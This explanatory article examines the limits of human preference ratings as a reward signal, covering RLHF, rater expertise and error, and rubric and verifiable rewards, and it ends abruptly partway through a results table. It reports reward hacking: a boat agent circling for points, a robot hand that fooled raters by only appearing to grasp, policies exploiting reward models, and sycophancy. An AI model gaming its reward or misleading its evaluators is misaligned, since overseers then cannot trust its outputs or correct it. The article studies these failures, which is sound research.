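# Limits of human preference feedback as a training signal for AI systems

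## What preference ratings are and when they are used instead of a fixed reward

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. The outputs may be two summaries of an article, two replies from a chatbot or two clips of a robot moving. AI developers collect many of these ratings and train systems on them, mostly for tasks where nobody knows how to write down what "better" means. The people who give the ratings, called raters, are either experts with training in the subject of the output or lay raters without it. For some tasks, whether the ratings are worth collecting depends on which kind of rater gives them.

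Ratings enter training through reinforcement learning. The system being trained, called the policy, produces an output and receives a number called the reward. Training then changes the policy slightly so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The developers' wishes affect the policy only through the reward, so if a bad output gets a high reward, training makes bad outputs more common just as effectively as it would good ones.

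### Where the reward comes from

The simplest training signal comes from a fixed reward function, a rule written in advance that scores every output without a person judging it. The points in a video game are one example. When the rule automatically checks correctness, researchers call it a verifiable reward. For example, a program might compare an answer with the known one, run a test suite on code, or pass a proof to a proof checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. A check returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing, and developers can work out in advance what they are pushing the model towards.

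Fixed rewards don't cover every task. For example, nobody has a program that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that existing checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A test suite will pass code that runs correctly even if no colleague could read it.

A rubric reaches further. It is a written list of criteria, each scored separately and then added up. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as a weighted sum:

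r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here each c is a criterion, s is the score on that criterion and w is its weight. Suppose the task is to write a letter of complaint to a landlord. A rubric might give 3 points for naming the defect and 2 for setting a deadline, and take away 4 for an unlawful threat. A letter that does all three gets 1 point. In training, the scorer is usually another language model, since no person could mark millions of letters. This introduces what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier. The rubric itself can also be flawed, so that a response gets full marks and is still poor, which is why *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rubric score as a proxy for quality.

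Developers can train a reward model on preference ratings to predict which output people would choose, then use its predictions to score new outputs, so nobody has to write down criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models of this sort apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Reward models can be opaque because a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that the number also reflects the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen.

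### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to score highly on a reward model learned from human ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps. RLHF normally starts from a language model that has already learned to produce text.

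Developers first collect comparisons by sampling two or more outputs from the model for the same prompt and having a rater pick the best one. Some rating screens also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the developers still reduced each rating to a plain choice before fitting the reward model. Such feedback is ordinal, meaning it records which output is better but not by how much, and theorists have since published a proof about this loss of information. If both replies are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one, so the chosen output may still be bad. Collecting comparisons is also expensive, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small and expects much of the earliest data to be thrown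 away.

Next comes the reward model. The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher than B, raters choose A about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 raises this to about 88%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If A leads by 1 and the rater chose A, the penalty (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and fitting moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

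The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a high reward is never evidence that an output is good in any absolute sense. The same gap of 1 can result when everyone finds A slightly better but wavers, or when 73 people in a hundred want A and the other 27 firmly want B.

In the last step, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the policy to raise the score. Developers almost always subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts away from the starting model. Shan and Shao write the objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models trained this way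 often learned to write nonsense that scored well.

That failure is an extreme case of overoptimisation, which means training so hard against an imperfect score that the score rises while real quality falls. It happens because a reward model is most accurate on outputs like those the raters saw, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outputs no rater has seen. Developers respond by collecting fresh ratings of the new outputs and repeating the training. How often to do so is a matter of judgement. Casper and colleagues note that too many rounds waste ratings, while too few let the policy produce outputs whose scores are unreliable.

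Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, so any flaw in the ratings directly affects the policy. Its loss makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one.

### What the case for ratings assumes

The usual argument for using preference ratings is that people can often recognise a good output they could not produce or specify. For example, a diner who cannot cook can tell which of two soups tastes better. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions behind preference data and says it also applies to AI models used as judges, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

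Preference ratings make use of people's ability to judge answers they could not write themselves. This helps only if the judgements are sound, which requires raters to see what matters, know enough to judge it, and broadly agree. For example, a reader with no knowledge of tax can say which of two explanations of a tax rule is easier to follow, and that judgement is useful, but they can say little about whether either one gets the rule right.

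Raters first need to see how two outputs differ, because a reward model can learn only from differences that affected somebody's choice. If the rating screen does not show a difference, such as what a program did to files the rater never opened, the choices contain no information about it, and fitting the model to them cannot recover it. Casper and colleagues call this partial observability, and they add that a shortage of time or attention can have the same effect. For example, a rater with five minutes will not see everything in a forty-page report, even if the whole report is available on the screen.

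Raters also need enough knowledge to judge what they see. A false step in a proof is visible to everyone who reads it, but a rater who cannot recognise it as false still has to choose, and will base the choice on something else. Lambert's list of known biases in preference data includes a liking for longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, good openings, and answers that agree with what the user already believes. The last of these contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user when it is not accurate or warranted. These biases probably do least harm where raters can judge the substance, because the substance then also influences their choice.

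Casper and colleagues report that in three early language-model projects, raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, which averages out. Raters also disagree because they want different things, and averaging then favors the majority's preference and treats the minority's as noise.

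Hiring experts deals with missing knowledge, but it does not give anybody more time, and experts may want different things just as lay people may.

### Why adding raters does not replace expertise

Individual ratings are noisy, but collecting more of them and taking the majority can help under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the theorem behind this approach to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote on a two-way question becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. His result assumes that the voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

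If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority label is correct about 84% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five raters are right, and those cases have probabilities of about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.17.

Now suppose answer A is plain and correct, while answer B reads better but contains an error that few people notice. Say one rater in five spots the error and chooses A. The rest judge by polish, which favours B, though a quarter of them still choose A. Each rater then has a 40% chance of being right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The majority of five such raters is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single rater.

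| Number of raters | Majority correct when each is right 70% of the time | Majority correct when each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Expertise alone can account for the difference between the columns. If 60% of raters in the example spot the flaw instead of 20%, and nothing else changes, each rater is right 70% of the time and the first column applies. Adding raters moves the label toward the truth if more than a third of them spot the flaw, and toward the wrong answer if fewer do. Expertise therefore sets a ceiling on accuracy, because adding raters can average out random slips but can't correct a shared error, which most raters make in the same direction because they don't see the flaw.

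The reward model learns raters' mistakes. If raters choose the correct answer over a polished but subtly wrong one 40% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the correct answer 0.41 points lower. More ratings make that estimate more precise but don't change its sign. Training against the reward model then makes polished, subtly wrong answers more common, which is worse than the original labelling mistake.

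Independence between raters' errors is also a strong assumption. Raters share schooling, instructions and misconceptions, and Casper and colleagues note that their mistakes can correlate. Replacing people with language models as judges does not obviously help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that the errors of nine model judges are so correlated that the panel is worth about two independent votes.

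### Tractable and fundamental problems, as researchers saw them in 2023

Casper and colleagues wrote their survey when RLHF had become the main way to prepare a language model for release, and they tried to set down in public what many developers already knew. They call 13 of the survey's 23 problems tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with them within RLHF, and the other 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method other than RLHF.

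The survey classes some problems with raters as tractable and others as fundamental. Partial observability counts as tractable because developers can show raters everything the policy has access to, though perhaps not in a form that anyone can digest. Careless mistakes also count as tractable, since better pay, working conditions and quality control reduce them. But the survey classes people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, because human cognitive capacity is limited and no procedure that relies on human judgments can avoid that limit. It classes models' ability to mislead raters as fundamental for a similar reason. Training rewards whatever raters approve of, and they may approve of a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

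Disagreement between people is also a fundamental problem, because a single reward function cannot represent people who want different things. The survey acknowledges that this limits alignment in general, not just RLHF.

Another fundamental problem is the trade-off between how much a form of feedback conveys and how easily raters can give it. In the survey's example, raters always recognise that type A actions are worth 1. They recognise that type B actions are worth 10 only 40% of the time, and see them as worthless the other 60%. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average, four times as much as A, even if every overlooked case counts as zero. Asking raters for scores would reveal B's higher average, but people find scoring harder than comparing and do it less consistently.

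The survey describes the line between the two groups as soft. Its verdict on difficult tasks combines two separate claims. The first is that some outputs will be beyond any person's ability to judge, and "fundamental" seems the right word for that limit. The second is that the raters a company hires, in the time it pays for, miss things a specialist would catch. Most of the survey's evidence is for the second claim, such as people overlooking security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. More money and expertise can help raters catch more of these errors, up to a point that differs from task to task.

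### How developers combine the sources now

Since then, automatic checks have come to supply much of the reward, and ratings have become one source among several. NVIDIA's report on an open language model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes a pipeline that uses all of them. The model first trains on 21 kinds of task at once, including mathematics, code, safety and puzzles. Most of the rewards are verifiable, but responses to one set of complex instructions are scored against a predetermined rubric. In the next stage, software engineering, the model repairs real code, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. RLHF comes last, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. Its reward model was trained on public collections of human preferences and some newly gathered ones, and was also used in the first stage.

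That reward model is a generative one, a newer type in which a language model writes out an assessment before giving a verdict. The older type returns only a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones, and so were harder to exploit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it is smaller than the policy. Generative reward models reduced the problem but left substantial failures, so the 2023 survey's point still holds. The developers responded by building a larger reward model and training it on more data.

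DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has moved further from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developers replaced the conventional reward model, which returns only a score, with the model under training acting as its own judge. They wrote rubrics to guide the training data and used reinforcement learning to improve the model's judging and answering together. The report credits this arrangement with better performance from a minimal set of human annotations. Needing so few annotations is appealing, but a judge that shares the policy's blind spots is far from the independent voter Condorcet assumed.

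The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either signal alone. Developers have to measure for each task whether a rubric or a set of comparisons gives the better signal.

In these pipelines, people now mostly help build the tasks and graders instead of rating each output. In *Thomson* (2026), programs check citation format and tool use, a language model judges style, and subject experts write the rubrics and supply comparisons that the developers use to calibrate that judge. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training on one set of expert-built software tasks, without any expert comparisons of outputs, raised a strong model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering, from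 86.9% to 92.1%. An hour of expert work is probably more useful this way, since one good rubric or task can be used to score any number of outputs. But the scoring is still limited by what the expert knows. If an expert doesn't know that a certain flaw exists, the rubric won't cover it, and every output with that flaw will score as though it were sound.

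## Robot movements and video games: goals that are easy to see and hard to write down

Anyone can tell without training whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but few people could write a formula that gives high scores to backflips and nothing else, because they would have to build it from joint angles, heights and speeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's choices between short video clips could replace the formula. Developers later applied the same method to language models.

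### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

The agent starts out moving at random. Every so often, the software shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The software leaves pairs marked "can't tell" out of the data.

The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each clip as the sum of the scores of its moments. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

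The agent trains on the predicted reward while people are still rating its behaviour, so their ratings cover new behaviour as it develops. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

The method needs little human time because the reward model does almost all the scoring. Raters spent three to five seconds on a comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours. That would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

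### The backflip

The researchers taught a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. A person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the agent gathered around 70 hours of simulated experience. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, compares this with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. Their formula multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor that grows with its height, joint movements and backward slide. A robot trained on the formula does flip, but the researchers found the flip "a lot less elegant". The formula has no term for the landing, whereas a person watching clips can mark down a bad landing without having thought of it beforehand.

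The comparison is informal, since the same team wrote the formula and judged the backflips' elegance. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers took part in the work, gave the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach with about half an hour of feedback. In the paper, however, the authors rated the backflips themselves.

They also used 800 comparisons to train a simulated cheetah to run on one leg. In the driving game Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to train an agent to stay level with other cars, although the game's own score rewards overtaking them.

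### Results against the true score

To measure how much is lost by using ratings, the researchers used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the score on the screen. They compared agents trained on human choices, agents trained on synthetic choices that a program computed from the true reward, and agents trained directly on the true reward.

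On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. They outperformed synthetic ones on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

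The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On most of them, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. Often it worked only as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers suggest that raters made mistakes, that different contractors rating the same run were inconsistent, and that their uneven pace concentrated the ratings on narrow stretches of play.

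The clearest failure was in Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing. An agent trained on synthetic choices between clips eventually performed nearly as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The problem was therefore probably that people struggled to interpret two-second clips, not that the agent learned from comparisons.

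In Enduro, by contrast, training on human ratings worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn even from attempts that fell short.

These results are weaker evidence about unaided lay judgement than they might seem. The contractors had written instructions that came close to restating the reward function. For Hopper, the first priority was moving to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes before rating. The standard robot tasks also penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but the researchers explain in the longer version that they removed those penalties because raters can't see torque in a video. The "true" score therefore left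 out a factor that the raters would have missed. Each human result also comes from a single training run.

### A game score that rewarded going in circles

Hand-written rewards can fail even when they look reasonable. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the aim.

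The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

Circling was the better strategy under that score. Suppose each target is worth one point and the course has 30 targets, so finishing the race earns at most 30 points. A lap of the lagoon earns 3, so the agent passes 30 on its eleventh lap and can keep scoring.

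DeepMind (2020) treats the boat game's points as a case of reward shaping, which means giving small rewards along the way so that a distant goal is easier to learn. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards only the change in value from one step to the next. The boat would then gain points by moving along the course and lose them by moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

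OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That is plausible, since anyone can see that a burning boat going the wrong way is racing badly. But the length of the clips would matter, because two seconds of a boat hitting a target could pass for good play, and the Atari raters were told to judge only what happened in the clip.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

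Agents can exploit human ratings too. In the post that announced the backflip, OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its success on a screen. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, attributes this to the raters seeing the scene from a single perspective.

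Telling a grasp from a miss takes no expertise, but a roboticist watching the same video could have made the same mistake, because from one angle a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. This is a very simple case of partial observability. Adding more raters would not have corrected the error, since they would have shared it.

The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for raters to judge. But a fix like this depends on somebody noticing the trick, and there was no sign of it in the ratings.

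### Preference rewards in robotics now

Robotics researchers still train systems on comparisons, but these now often come from models or automatic rules rather than people. Human comparisons are expensive, and people don't always agree, even about robot movements. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes crowd workers who disagree about the same pair of clips, and some who change their own answer when they see a pair again.

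In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made their comparisons without new human ratings. They paired successful attempts with failed ones, videos of the right task with videos of another, and normal videos with partly rewound ones. They then measured how well a reward model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model that learned only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

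Comparisons also seem easier to get right than scores when models do the judging, as Christiano and colleagues found with people. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *TrustRoboReward* that models' choices between robot videos match human judgement better than the models' scores from 1 to 5 do. In about 20% of their training pairs, the chosen video had the lower score.

For a task with a clear end point, a person can mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on such marks and on scores from two models, one of which they had built for the purpose. They then ran 20 trials of each task.

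| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person marking success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, a purpose-built reward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 80% and 90% is only two attempts. The gap on the monkey task is larger, and the person did better on both tasks.

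In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared learned, hand-written and model-written rewards, using simulated four-legged robots that had to run at a set speed over four kinds of terrain. The expert's hand-written reward had ten terms, including the torque penalty that a person watching a video could not apply. For the learned reward, a language model read numerical records of pairs of runs and compared the two runs separately on speed, stability and smoothness. This reward did at least as well as the expert's on every terrain and better on some. With reward code written by a language model, the robots' performance levelled off at a lower level.

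The language model agreed with the expert's reward more often when it judged the three criteria separately. It agreed 63% of the time when it gave one overall verdict. When asked repeatedly about one criterion at a time, it agreed 88% of the time on speed, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. Chen and colleagues also rewarded the robot only for changes in its score, much as in potential-based shaping, and results were much worse without this. But people still chose the criteria, described them in detail and set their weights, so the method uses some human expertise in reward design.

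Other researchers combine preferences with reward functions written by people or language models. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model proposes reward functions for a robot's gait and people rank the resulting gaits. The error against a known target was 0.223, compared with 0.455 for preference learning alone and 0.821 for the language model alone. As few as four queries were enough. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes using preferences to improve a hand-written or model-written reward. In *CoRe* (2026), a language model refines the reward function while a model that can interpret video supplies the preferences.

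Where a reliable check exists, it still looks like the safer reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. With Robometer as the reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's record of whether the task was complete as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. They then tested the trained policies on a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

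Robometer gave low scores to most failed attempts, in which the robot hardly moved anything. But opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored about as well as success, so training made both successes and wrong-drawer openings more common. Luo and colleagues removed the problem by changing what the reward model saw, much as OpenAI had done for its raters with the white lines. They redrew each video with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

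On a real robot, a completion signal may need extra sensors or a person watching, so learned rewards remain attractive despite these faults. Incomplete camera views also remain a problem. *SOLE-R1* (2026) lists views that leave an object's state unclear as a recurring cause of error in models that reward robots from video. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 automatic evaluators on videos of real robots, and none of them signalled when the decisive view was missing. The raters of 2017 could at least answer "can't tell", and were instructed to expect this when a pendulum swung off the side of the screen. That option didn't help with the false grasp, because the raters didn't know they were missing anything.

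## Summaries and research reports: quality that readers judge against a source

People rating a summary can check it against the original text, unlike the people who had only one camera's view of a robot hand. Most readers can therefore find an error in a summary of an everyday text if they check for one. Checking takes longer for longer sources, which range from a Reddit post of a few hundred words to the many web pages behind a research report.

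Summarising became the standard language example for RLHF because people easily recognise a good summary, yet two good summaries of the same news story can share hardly any words. Developers used to train models mainly to imitate human-written summaries. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), this training does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice of synonym.

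### A score that counts shared words

ROUGE, the usual fixed score for summaries, measures overlap with a reference summary written by a person. One version takes the share of the reference's words that also appear in the new summary, and another does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. For example, if a town council has decided not to close a library, the reference might read "The council voted on Monday to keep the town library open."

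| New summary | Reference words it shares (of 11) | Neighbouring pairs it shares (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Monday to close the town library. | 9 | 7 |
| Councillors have decided that the library will not shut. | 2 | 0 |

The first summary reverses the decision but scores far higher. ROUGE gives "keep", one word out of eleven, no more weight than "on", and it gives no credit for a correct paraphrase.

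*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compares ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and finds that ROUGE can hardly pick out the ones people like. It correlates well with human judgement when researchers compare whole systems, probably because errors on single articles average out. But ROUGE is weakest at scoring individual summaries, which reinforcement learning requires.

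ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation. On pairs from a model trained on human preferences, the rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

The reference summaries may be poor. On a standard collection of news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference and found that the reference left out a key point in 13 and contained information that was not in the article in 10. This is probably because the references were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

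### Training on comparisons of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. They used Reddit posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships, and limited the summaries to 48 tokens, or about 35 words. Raters made about 65,000 comparisons.

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much more work into training and managing their raters. They gave them paid training that explained the researchers' own choices, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Before comparing two summaries, raters also wrote down what they understood from each one without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that a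 reader who already knew the story might miss.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. So some of the original disagreement probably arose because one person had overlooked details, although people may also give way in a discussion.

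Some raters disagreed because they had different priorities. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was hard, a woman who had grown up without her mother posted that she was worried about crying while she shopped for a wedding dress. One summary wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses, but it also covered her problems with her bridesmaids. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one, a disagreement that more knowledge of weddings would not have settled.

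Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate references, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries tend to cover more, but after the researchers corrected for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model to the references about 65% of the time.

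These models are tiny by today's standards, and the comparison was also incomplete. The ratings took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have people spend as many hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the amount of careful human work rather than from the use of ratings.

### Pushing the reward model too hard

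The same study contains one of the best-known demonstrations of overoptimisation. The researchers trained several policies against an early version of the reward model, varying the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. As training continued, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and the gap widened until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, a heavily trained policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of a post about a landlord and a broken fridge also used "stubbornly postponees", and both summaries ended with a profane plea for change.

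Tests of the final reward models suggest how this can happen. The researchers took stories from a forum where people confess embarrassing mistakes and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 25% of the time. Most of the training posts came from forums where people ask for advice, so good summaries there probably often included the question. A policy that learns to add such features everywhere raises its score without writing better summaries.

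The larger reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. When they selected by ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected by a reward model.

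Raters would reject a garbled phrase like "stubbornly postponees" at a glance, so a new round of comparisons could correct it. A false statement in a fluent summary is harder to correct, because raters may miss it unless they check the source.

### The flaws that raters missed

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice, because "one simply has to read the original article". Two years later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, measured how often raters noticed flaws in summaries of longer texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022).

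Each summary answered a question about a passage, such as what the setting of a story was. In one example, a model described a medieval kingdom but missed that the story took place in the video game Minecraft. The main test used passages of about 1,500 to 2,900 words. One person wrote a misleading summary with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded the flaw. Other raters then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit.

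Raters working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while raters who also saw eight criticisms written by a language model found it 45% of the time. The assisted raters were still selective about the model's suggestions. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters.

Raters also judged the model's own summaries more harshly when they could see the model's criticisms of them. Unaided raters found fault with 54% of the summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With the criticisms on screen, they found fault with 78%, and the average fell to 4.9. A reward model trained on the unaided scores would have learned to score many of these summaries higher than the same pool of raters did with help.

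These flaws were planted to be hard to catch, and the instructions told raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often raters catch ordinary errors. Comparing two summaries might make some errors easier to spot, because the summaries would contradict each other.

The model had learned to criticise summaries by training on the work of the same pool of raters, so it brought in no specialist knowledge. It mostly pointed to faults that the raters could confirm once they looked. They lacked attention, and a more qualified person reading equally quickly might have missed the same faults.

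Assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise an answer as flawed but not explain why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. More encouragingly, OpenAI's post about the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that increasing a model's size improved its criticisms more than its summaries. Researchers have since tried AI critics on code.

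### Why an unnoticed flaw sends no correction

A flaw that no rater notices doesn't affect anyone's choice, so training on those choices can't correct it. If the flaw comes with something raters like, as when an invented detail makes a summary seem more complete, training will make it more common.

Training can discourage a flaw even if some raters miss it. Suppose a flawed summary competes with a sound one, and everyone who notices the flaw rejects it. If 27% notice, the flawed summary still wins when more than about 68% of those who miss the flaw prefer it, because 0.73 × 0.68 is roughly one half. If 45% notice, it needs more than about 91% of the rest. An improvement of the size Saunders and colleagues measured could therefore make training penalize a flaw it would otherwise reward, even though most raters still miss it.

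### Comparing long research reports

Language models now also search the web and write long reports with citations, a task developers often call deep research. A typical request in one recent dataset is to identify the breed of cat that probably inspired the Cheshire Cat in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the usual colours of its coat and eyes. No automatic check covers the whole of such a report, and a rater would have to open its sources one by one to verify it.

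Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports. They hired 16 raters with at least a master's degree, and three of them judged each pair. Lv and colleagues call the raters experts but rotated them across questions on law, health, business, art and many other subjects, so many were probably well-educated lay readers of the reports they judged.

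Two raters agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the study's inter-rater reliability was therefore 0.428 (21.4/50). Reliability was higher for law (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

Lv and colleagues wanted the detail of a rubric without paying experts to write one for every question, so they used people's comparisons of paired reports to train a language model to write rubrics. For each question, the model writes a rubric, and a second model uses it to score both reports. The rubric writer earns +1 if the report that people preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. Its reward also includes a judge model's rating of the rubric and a penalty for broken formatting.

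They tested the methods on comparisons they had held back from training:

| Method | How often it favoured the report that raters preferred |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing between the reports directly | 59.9% |
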